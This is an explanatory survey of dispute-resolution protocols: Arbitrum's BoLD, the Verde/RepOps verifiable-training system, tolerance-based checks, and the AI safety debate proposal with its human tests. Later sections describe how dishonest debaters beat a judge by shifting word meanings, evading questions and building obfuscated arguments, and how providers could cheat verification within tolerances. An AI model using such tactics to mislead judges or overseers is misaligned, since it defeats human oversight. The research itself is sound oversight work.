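Arbitrum launched BoLD on a test network on 11 December 2024 and on its main network on 12 February 2025. No dispute on the main network appears to be documented. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* demonstrates a dispute by replaying events from Sepolia, a test network.

There may have been no disputes because the deposits deter attackers, because nobody has wanted to attack, or because an attacker is still looking for a flaw. The absence of disputes gives some reassurance that the assertions were true, since anyone can re-execute the transactions and could find a false assertion that had been accepted. It does not show that defenders could raise thousands of ETH within days, or get their moves onto Ethereum while an attacker was trying to stop them. The test disputes show that the software can work through the levels, but the participants didn't have millions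 of dollars at stake.

Arbitrum's Security Council provides protection outside the dispute process. In April 2026, it temporarily replaced a contract on Ethereum to freeze about 30,766 ETH held by someone who had exploited another project (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). If the Council can do this, it could also intervene after a dispute went wrong. Users then have to trust the Council as well as the protocol, and it is harder to credit Arbitrum's uneventful record to BoLD alone.

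The Council changed BoLD itself around the start of October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* describes a safeguard that anyone can trigger if the final check accepts two contradictory answers. Triggering it stops settlement and makes unconfirmed withdrawals wait. It is meant for cases where Ethereum, as the judge, gets the last instruction wrong. The safeguard is probably the "OSP Soundness Guard", which Arbitrum's *Security audit reports* lists as audited by the security firm Trail of Bits in September.

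The deadlines may also change. Offchain Labs plans to add cryptographic proofs of correct execution, which could cut the wait for a withdrawal to a few hours, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours*. The plan would keep the dispute process. At the time of the article, it still needed a vote by Arbitrum's token holders and was not in use.

### Watching, responding and paying

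In refereed delegation, the client sees at once when two servers return different results, but on Arbitrum a false assertion goes unnoticed until someone re-executes the transactions. One honest validator is enough to catch it, but everyone may be relying on someone else to check. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) calls this the verifier's dilemma. Even when checking takes little work, assuming that someone else has done it takes less.

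People with money on Arbitrum have a reason to protect it, as its documentation argues, but each benefits just as much if someone else does the work. If validators always checked, attackers would have no reason to post false assertions, so a validator could save money by not checking. But if every validator stopped checking, an attack would succeed, and checking would become worthwhile again. The documentation cites research that found no stable outcome in which each party sticks to one choice unless validators have an incentive to check. Without one, they check only some of the time.

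BoLD doesn't pay validators for checking. Arbitrum planned to pay the active proposer, the validator currently posting assertions, about 3% to 4% a year on its deposit, but as compensation for locking up the money. The documentation mentions a possible addition called "attention challenges", which would reward validators for doing their job. *Looking for Attention* (2025) studies random tests of this kind, which serve the same purpose as TrueBit's planted errors.

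By default, an Arbitrum node runs in "watchtower" mode, in which it needs no funds and can raise an alarm but takes no action on Ethereum. If it detects an error, someone else has to post the correct assertion and the deposit before the deadline. A defender who can't afford the deposit alone can set up a pool, and others can check the assertion themselves before contributing. They have about 6.4 days to raise the money.

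Even a defender with enough money needs to get each move recorded in time. This is harder on a network that settles its disputes on Arbitrum instead of Ethereum, because each move could wait 24 hours if the operator that orders Arbitrum's transactions is offline or censoring them. A dispute with 50 moves could then be delayed by 50 days. BoLD includes an optional feature that shortens the wait after repeated delays.

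Deposits were hard to set for Arbitrum Nova, a smaller network from the same developers. Nova held about $46 million when the FAQ compared the two networks, so deposits on the scale of Arbitrum One's would have been a large share of its funds, and few people would have had a reason to put them up. Smaller deposits would have made delay attacks cheaper. The FAQ therefore recommended that Nova keep its list of approved validators.

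## Verde: disputes over neural network training

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest servers running the same program get exactly the same result. When they train a neural network, their results often differ, even with the same code, data and random seed. Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Each addition is therefore rounded, and the order of the additions can change the total.

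Szasz (2025) shows this with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) it can store only even whole numbers.

| Order of addition | After the first addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 + 1, rounded to 2^53 | 2^53 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2 | 2^53 + 2 |

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel threads. Different types of GPU split it differently, so their results can differ slightly. Each training step starts from the results of the step before, so these small differences can grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The models ended up with different weights (the numbers a network learns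 in training). Such models can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions.

Rounding differences between GPUs break the descent. Suppose two servers with different GPUs train a model for 8,000 steps, and one cheats at step 5,287. Their weights already differ in the last digits after step 1, so their hashes differ from then on. The referee looks for the first disagreement, finds a harmless rounding difference in step 1, and never reaches step 5,287. If it repeats step 1, it will side with whichever server rounds the way its own machine does, and that may be the cheat. Two honest servers would end up in the same dispute, and at least one would lose.

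### From a training run to one operator

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Its authors come from New York University, a16z crypto research and Gensyn, the company that sells the system. The dispute protocol, also called Verde, requires honest servers' results to match bit for bit, and a separate software library, RepOps, ensures that they do.

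Verde first looks for the disputed training step. A server can hash the entire training state after any step, but doing so after every step would be slow. For Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, one hash took about 15 seconds. The servers therefore save only a few checkpoints at first and rerun part of the training if there is a dispute.

In the example, each server saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds that they first differ at step 5,600. Both servers rerun steps 5,201 to 5,600, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee narrows the dispute to steps 5,281 to 5,300. The servers rerun those 20 steps with a hash after each one, and the hashes first differ at step 5,287. Each server then runs that step once more for the next search, bringing its total to 421 repeated steps, or about 5% of the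 training. With 100 checkpoints at a time, each server would repeat about 1%, but storing the weights of Llama-8B would take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

A single training step is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde breaks it into a computation graph, which lists every operator (a basic calculation such as a matrix multiplication) and shows which results feed into which. The graph covers running the model, calculating the change to each weight, and applying those changes. For each operator, a server records the type of calculation, its connections, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first search is the root of a hash tree over these records, so the server can't substitute different records at this stage.

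The referee finds the first record on which the servers differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If the servers list different operators or connections, the referee consults the model that the client specified.

- If they list different inputs, the referee checks where the input came from. A weight must appear in the starting checkpoint, and a server can prove that it does with a short path of hashes. An intermediate result must appear among the outputs of an earlier operator, on which the servers already agree.

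- If they list the same inputs and different outputs, the referee obtains the inputs and runs the operator itself.

Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most language models can be split further into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so they left using a smart contract as the referee to future work.

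### Fixing the order of operations

RepOps makes every machine add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel, since they are independent, but it adds the products within each entry one at a time. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework, using Nvidia's optimized operators. The table shows how much longer RepOps took. Inference means running a trained model.

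| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The Verde paper gives inconsistent overheads for large matrix multiplications. Its introduction gives a figure of less than 30%, but its benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. Paying two servers to train Llama-1B on A100s would cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run, and on T4s about 9.5 times as much. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

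These benchmarks used 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU at a time, whereas large models usually train at lower precision on many GPUs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), all at Gensyn, report a more realistic test in *OPEN-1B*. They used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs, which took 29.5 days. Ordinary PyTorch would have been about five times as fast. That comparison favours RepOps, which used 8-bit arithmetic in much of the model while PyTorch used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic on one machine with eight GPUs, PyTorch was 12 times as fast. The 67% in the table is therefore probably a poor guide to what a client would pay for a large training run.

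Fixing the order of addition was not enough to get the same bits from Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes the other machines do this too. Donaghy and colleagues also had to fix the random numbers, the order of the training data and the way the GPUs combine their results.

Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every training step, and anyone can replay a step on a home computer and check the result against its hash. This is a leaf audit, with no second server to identify a wrong step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, and they hope that many auditors will together cover them all.

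A referee could imitate the GPU instead of slowing it down. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system called Hawkeye exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. That covers one important operator, but not a whole training step.

### Recording how one machine rounded

Before Verde, Srivastava and colleagues had found a way for two machines to reach the same result without adding in the same order. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each operation. The rounding removes most differences, but not all. If the trainer gets 7.4999 and the auditor gets 7.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 7 and 8. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down too.

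The auditor must not copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both would round to 7 on their own, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. For every pairing of their three GPU types, the trainer and the auditor got identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 was about 20 MB per step, but the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries.

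The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice over the final model. If n results fall close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can round each one either way and choose among 2^n models that would all pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choosing this way, because all these models come from the correct data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Arun and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee the method's assumption that hardware differences stay within the extra digits.

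### Accepting small differences

The parties can also let each machine compute as it normally does and accept results that are close enough. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute protocol of this kind. A provider runs a model and commits to the output. A challenger reruns it, and if the results differ by more than a set tolerance, the provider splits the computation graph into slices. The challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the tolerance, and they repeat the process on that slice until one operator remains. The tolerances must be fixed in advance, because otherwise two honest challengers could pick different slices.

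Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance for the final check. One comes from the mathematics of rounding. If u is the largest relative error in one rounding, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, this factor is about 0.024%. Because rounding errors partly cancel, a statistical version of the bound that holds with at least 99.93% probability is about 16 times tighter in this case.

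The other kind comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far the outputs of each operator differed, and multiplied the differences by three for safety. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. But to apply the measured tolerances, a committee has to rerun the operator and vote, and most of its members must be honest, whereas refereed delegation needs only one honest server.

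A dishonest provider can make any change that stays within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues tested how much harm this could do by altering the intermediate results of three models as far as the tolerance allowed, to try to change the final answer. Under the strict worst-case bound, they succeeded in 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, a text classifier, when they aimed for the easiest answers to reach. Under the statistical bound, they never succeeded with BERT-large, but they changed the next word fragment chosen by Qwen3-8B, a language model, in up to 2.4% of attempts. Every attack failed under the measured tolerances.

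The last result is encouraging, but the researchers were attacking their own system, and a stronger attack might work. They also attacked only one word fragment at a time. A long answer contains thousands, and for some of them the model's top two choices may be so close that a small change could switch them.

Tolerances also undermine the lemma that a wrong parent has a wrong child. In the example with eight numbers, suppose the judge accepts any leaf that is within 0.2 of its true value. The claimant adds 0.125 to every number and gets a total of 32 instead of 31. The sums agree at every level, and every leaf passes. The challenger knows that the total is wrong but has no leaf that the judge would reject.

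A descent therefore needs either honest parties who commit to the same answer or a justified rule for how far their answers may differ at each level of the tree. The same problem arises if the judges are people who don't always give the same answer. For addition, the tolerance for a parent must be at least the sum of the tolerances for its children. That sum is 1.6 in the example, so the judge would have to accept 32 as close enough. Adding up worst cases over the thousands of operators in a neural network would allow almost any answer, and Yao and colleagues don't attempt it. They rely on measurements in which differences between GPUs did not build up from one operator to the next.

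An inference check that examines many answers together might also miss a provider's tampering with one short answer. One method in *DiFR* (2025), for example, reliably detects a misconfigured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, but its result applies only to the batch as a whole.

Tolerances are harder to set for training. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* argues that methods that allow small differences fail there because the differences grow as training goes on. Gensyn sells an alternative to such methods, but experiments by Srivastava and colleagues also showed the differences growing. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by restarting the comparison at regular checkpoints. The provider commits to all its checkpoints, and a committee then replays randomly chosen intervals between them. The committee compares gradients (the numbers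 that determine how the weights should change), using the differences seen in honest runs to set the tolerance. Every attack tested in the paper failed, including one designed to stay within the tolerance.

OVIG uses a random audit instead of a descent, and the provider's deposit has to make up for the errors that the audit misses. Suppose cheating would be worth $1 million to the provider and the audit would catch it 5% of the time. If honest providers fail 0.5% of audits, OVIG's formula requires a penalty of about $21 million, less the provider's fee.

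Su and colleagues say that OVIG isn't meant to catch deviations too small to show up in the gradients. Each interval also starts from the provider's own checkpoint, so any change the tolerance lets through carries over into the next interval. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design in which protected hardware spot-checks GPU training, keeps running totals of such changes. The hardware certifies the finished model only if the totals stay within set limits.

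## Debate in ordinary language: the 2018 proposal and the tests with people

Verde's referee can run the disputed operator, because an operation such as matrix multiplication has an exact definition. But an English sentence may have several reasonable meanings, and a reader may not know enough to tell whether it is true. Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless proposed settling disputes over such sentences by following one branch, with a person as the judge, and then tested the method with people.

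Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor check. People can train a robot to do a backflip without knowing how to control its joints, because they can see whether the backflip was good. But an answer to a hard question may have a flaw they would miss. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be flawed too, and so may the reply. Irving and colleagues therefore let two systems answer each other until a person can tell which is right.

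### The debate game

Both agents see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. That agent wins and the other loses. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since they choose their own answers and may give the same one.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

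Each reply takes up one point, so the debate follows a single path through all the arguments the agents could have had, and they never list everything that matters about the two places. If Alice answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The tree here consists of possible moves, which is not quite the same as a tree of claims and subclaims, but Barnes told Filan that the two are closely related.

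The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn to argue honestly, because honest arguments win. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, since another model can learn to predict their verdicts.

### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

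To find out how much such a game could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as n² or n³. They showed that if both agents play perfectly, the game can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

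The proof turns a chain of "there is" and "for every" into moves. For example, one claim is that there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which x + y + z = 2, where each number is 0 or 1. Alice defends the claim, so she picks x and z, and Bob picks y. She starts with x = 1 and then picks whichever number Bob didn't, so the total is always 2. If she had started with x = 0, Bob would have picked 0 and she would have lost. The judge adds up only one of the eight ways to fill in the three numbers, and with n numbers would still check only one of the 2^n ways.

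The number of moves determines which problems the game can settle. With no moves, the judge works alone and can settle the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. With one move, Alice can supply a solution for the judge to check, which covers the problems in NP. Each further alternation between Alice and Bob lets the game reach one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle the problems in PSPACE.

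The halving search from refereed delegation shows why. Suppose Alice claims that a program with s bits of memory will answer yes. The memory has at most 2^s states, so the program either finishes within 2^s steps or repeats itself forever. Alice's claim therefore means that there is a middle state that the program reaches in the first half of its run, and from which it reaches a yes in the second half. Alice names the middle state and Bob picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after s rounds the judge checks a single step.

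Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They don't expect training to produce perfect players, and a person isn't a fixed program. People may also hold on to their existing beliefs whatever the debaters tell them.

The halving argument also fails if the run involves chance. Suppose Alice claims that 100 flips of a fair coin all came up heads, which has a chance of 1 in 2^100. Bob can narrow the dispute to any single flip, but heads is an ordinary result for one flip, so the judge has no reason to reject it. The parties could fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game well.

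They also doubted that one path would be enough when an answer depends on many pieces of evidence. One agent can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They weren't sure this gives the right outcome in general, though it works perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple rule such as addition.

### Debating with pixels

AI systems in 2018 were far from being able to argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. When the pixels were chosen at random instead of by debaters, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters were search programs rather than trained networks, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move.

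The honest debater's win rates given earlier are averages over who moved first. The table shows the two cases separately.

| Pixels | First to move | Liar leaves the digit open | Liar names the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The order of play mattered less when the liar had to name a digit in advance, even though it could still choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels, the honest debater gained 17 points by moving second when the liar could leave its digit open, but only three when it had to name one. A liar that hasn't named a digit can wait to see which pixels are revealed and choose a wrong digit that fits them.

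The lies that still worked mostly involved an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel per debate. In one imagined exchange, Alice points to the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. She replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob has to invent another story. Eventually their disagreement narrows to one pixel, which Alice reveals. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge, but they left a proper test to future work.

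### Tests with physics questions

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests with harder questions that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters knew physics that the judges didn't. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The target was this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, not just a slight one.

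At first the debaters exchanged free text. Judges hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, tended to rush. The researchers then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one. Some dishonest debaters framed the problem in a misleading way and then said only things that were true within that setup, so the honest debater had to attack a series of true statements.

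A more attentive judge would not have solved this because, as Barnes told Filan, someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot know which accusation to follow up. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The researchers therefore introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four short claims each, and then object to each other's arguments. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the last round decides the whole debate. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, to make the test hard to pass.

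The debates now followed one branch, as in the disputes over computer programs. This made it harder for dishonest debaters to change the subject, but they could still shift the meaning of their words.

### Five primes between 0 and 10

There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a dishonest claimant says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The claimant lists 2, 3 and 5 if the challenger picks the first half, and 5 and 7 if the challenger picks the second. Either list looks fine to a judge who sees only that half, and the addition is correct too.

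The claimant has counted the number 5 in both halves. Whether this is allowed depends on what "between" means.

| "Between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | the halves overlap |
| only the upper end | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | the second count is wrong |
| only the lower end | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | the first count is wrong |
| neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | both counts are wrong |

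The argument fails under every definition, so the challenger can always find the error if the claimant sticks to one. But the claimant can wait to see which half the challenger picks, then choose a definition under which that half holds. This is possible because the claimant has committed to the numbers three and two but not to what they count, and it has the same effect as making up the sums after seeing the branch.

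Barnes and colleagues saw the same trick in the physics debates. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't show that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. When the opponent attacked a step, the debater used the meaning that made that step true.

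The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous debater, because the debaters had 250 characters for a whole argument and the honest one had to be vague about some things too. An honest debater could try to explain the double meaning, but the explanation didn't reliably work within that limit.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because they couldn't foresee every question an opponent might ask. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened since.

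This became cross-examination, which uses saved copies of the debaters to commit them to what they originally meant. The system saves a copy each time a debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. Under the rules, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it.

In the primes example, the challenger asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second half contains only the prime 7, and the challenger picks that half. If the copy says both ends count, the challenger objects that the two halves overlap. If the claimant later switches definitions, it contradicts the copy, and the challenger can show the judge both answers.

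The copy could also answer at random, but the challenger can ask the same question of several copies that can't communicate with one another. If each copy picks one of two definitions by a coin flip, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512. If each gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the ten will contradict one another only about 65% of the time, but the challenger can then predict the usual answer and pick the branch that answer makes false.

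A saved copy therefore works as a commitment to answers nobody has written down. It takes little of the judge's time because the debaters ask their questions separately and quote only the answers they need.

### Where cross-examination can fail

A copy may give an evasive answer, which the opponent can show the judge. A debater who wouldn't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. Barnes and colleagues think this will usually be enough, but accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still win.

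The honest debater also has to predict how the copies will answer, or it won't know which branch to pick. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A reader of their post objected that the two debaters may spend their effort on different things, each working out its own side. Irving and colleagues had already suggested letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which would help the honest debater predict the answers.

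Training may also fail to converge. Each debater has to be unpredictable to a copy of itself on the other side while giving the same answers as the copies on its own side. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the tests with people needed a substitute. If a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the two debaters can go back to that statement, settle what it meant, and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

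Another plan uses teams of two. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben has changed what he meant. Ben's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the same question as Ben. Ann's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Ben's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Ann's team.

The researchers had not tested this plan, and readers of the post soon found weaknesses in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than an even chance of winning should always issue a challenge. One reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question instead, with Ben's team losing if the two partners answered differently. But Ann could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree about it. Another reader pointed out that Ben and his partner could agree to answer yes to everything.

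### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can't settle any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out which side wins by going through every possible debate, using only enough memory for one debate at a time. The halving search has a corresponding limit, since the claimant has to write down each middle state and the judge has to be able to read it.

Barnes and colleagues consider a program whose state is longer than the whole debate, so the claimant can only loosely describe the state at the middle of the run. A vast number of exact states may fit the description and agree with the first half of the run, and just as many may fit it and agree with the second half, even if no state agrees with both. The challenger can't use a manageable number of questions to show that no state fits both halves.

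With cross-examination, the challenger can ask a copy of the claimant from the start of the debate for any bit of any state. Copies that answer consistently have in effect committed to the whole history, much as a party does in Arbitrum's protocol when it posts a hash root. The challenger follows the error down to one step, which involves only a few bits, and the judge checks those bits. If the claimant changes one of them to make the step look right, the challenger asks the early copies for the same bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

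Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. The result fits with a theorem from around 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate. Like the PSPACE result, the cross-examination result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

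### Other changes to the rules

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several more ways in which dishonest debaters won, with a change to the rules for each.

Under the earlier rules, the honest debater had to attack a subclaim, and had nothing false to attack if the dishonest debater gave subclaims that were all true but didn't support the conclusion. Each round now includes an extra question about which answer to the main question is better, given the answers in that round. The honest debater can choose this question as the branch and argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. With the eight numbers, the judge could settle such an objection by doing one addition. Ordinary language has no agreed rule for combining the answers, so the objection needs a debate of its own.

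Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. "The King of France is bald" is an example, since France has no king. The debaters therefore give competing answers to each question, and the judge decides which is better, not whether a statement is true.

Debates could also go on forever. When the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next branch, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and never reach a claim the judge could decide. Endless debates are as bad as wrong verdicts because they are useless for training. Under the new rule, a debater has to give up a small part of its score to choose the branch. If neither does, the debate ends, and if both do, the system picks one of them at random.

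Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice deducts 2. An honest debater who knows where the error is can make ten choices, lose 20 points, and win 100 by exposing it. A dishonest debater who makes ten choices in a sound argument also loses 20 points, but finds no error at the end.

Probabilities caused a different problem, because a debater could win by exaggerating. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual result, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of that probability. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one. When it is false, the dishonest debater scores about 5.3 lower, having given that result a 0.01% chance against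 the honest debater's 2%. On average, exaggerating lowers the debater's score by about 0.09 per question.

A debater may also know that two claims can't both be true but not know which is false. If it gives each a probability of 50%, it seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let it answer the second question on the assumption that the opponent's answer to the first was right. It can then say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has a 0% chance if the first is true.

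The researchers also changed how they chose judges. They accepted people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who still needed the debaters' help.

### What the tests established

These tests were good at finding weaknesses, but they are poor evidence that the final rules work. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. The researchers published their rules and the failures that led to them, but no success rate to compare with the 90% target. In August 2020 they were still asking for volunteers to attack the protocol and offering $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, according to *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. By December they had also found obfuscated arguments, a problem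 that none of the rule changes could fix.

Much of the later work with language models used simpler debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue about a text, and the judge can read only verified quotes from it. The researchers compared this with a single model arguing for one answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a similar setup with two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and trained the debaters against copies of themselves. Such studies can show whether arguments from both sides help a judge, but they don't test whether following one branch can settle a whole tree.

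Anthropic deliberately abandoned the tree structure in the debates it described in late 2023. Judges read the whole exchange instead of concentrating on one disputed point. The researchers expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible.

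## Obfuscated arguments: when neither side can find the wrong branch

A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. The lemma still holds, so if the subclaims would together imply the conclusion, at least one of them is false. But the challenger has to pick one to dispute, and the lemma doesn't identify which one is false. The rules for debates in ordinary language depended on the debaters knowing where the error was, because the judge couldn't know.

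In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often gain an advantage with what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument is too long to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

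Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier that perfect play in a debate can take more computing power than any debater has. The new finding was that people could often create this problem in ordinary language, and that it was hard to tell from honest play.

### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding those primes is very hard, and in the example neither debater can do it. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

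The honest debater says that the number has a factor other than 1 and itself, and can prove this without finding one. For example, by a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. A computer can do the same kind of calculation for a 617-digit number in a fraction of a second.

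The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors, picks a number X, and makes two subclaims:

- There is no prime factor below X.
- There is no prime factor above X.

If both were true, the conclusion would follow. Exactly one of them is false if the debaters consider only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048, since one of its two primes is below the square root and the other is above it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the smaller prime seems equally likely to be above or below X.

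The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false, but not which. If it could always tell, it could keep asking for the false half to be split. The square root of RSA-2048 is less than 2^1024, so at most 1,024 correct choices would leave only one number, the smaller prime factor. Reliably identifying the false branch would therefore amount to factoring RSA-2048.

Commitment doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater can commit from the start to answering "no factor" for every range. Every saved copy will give the same answer, so cross-examination will find no contradiction.

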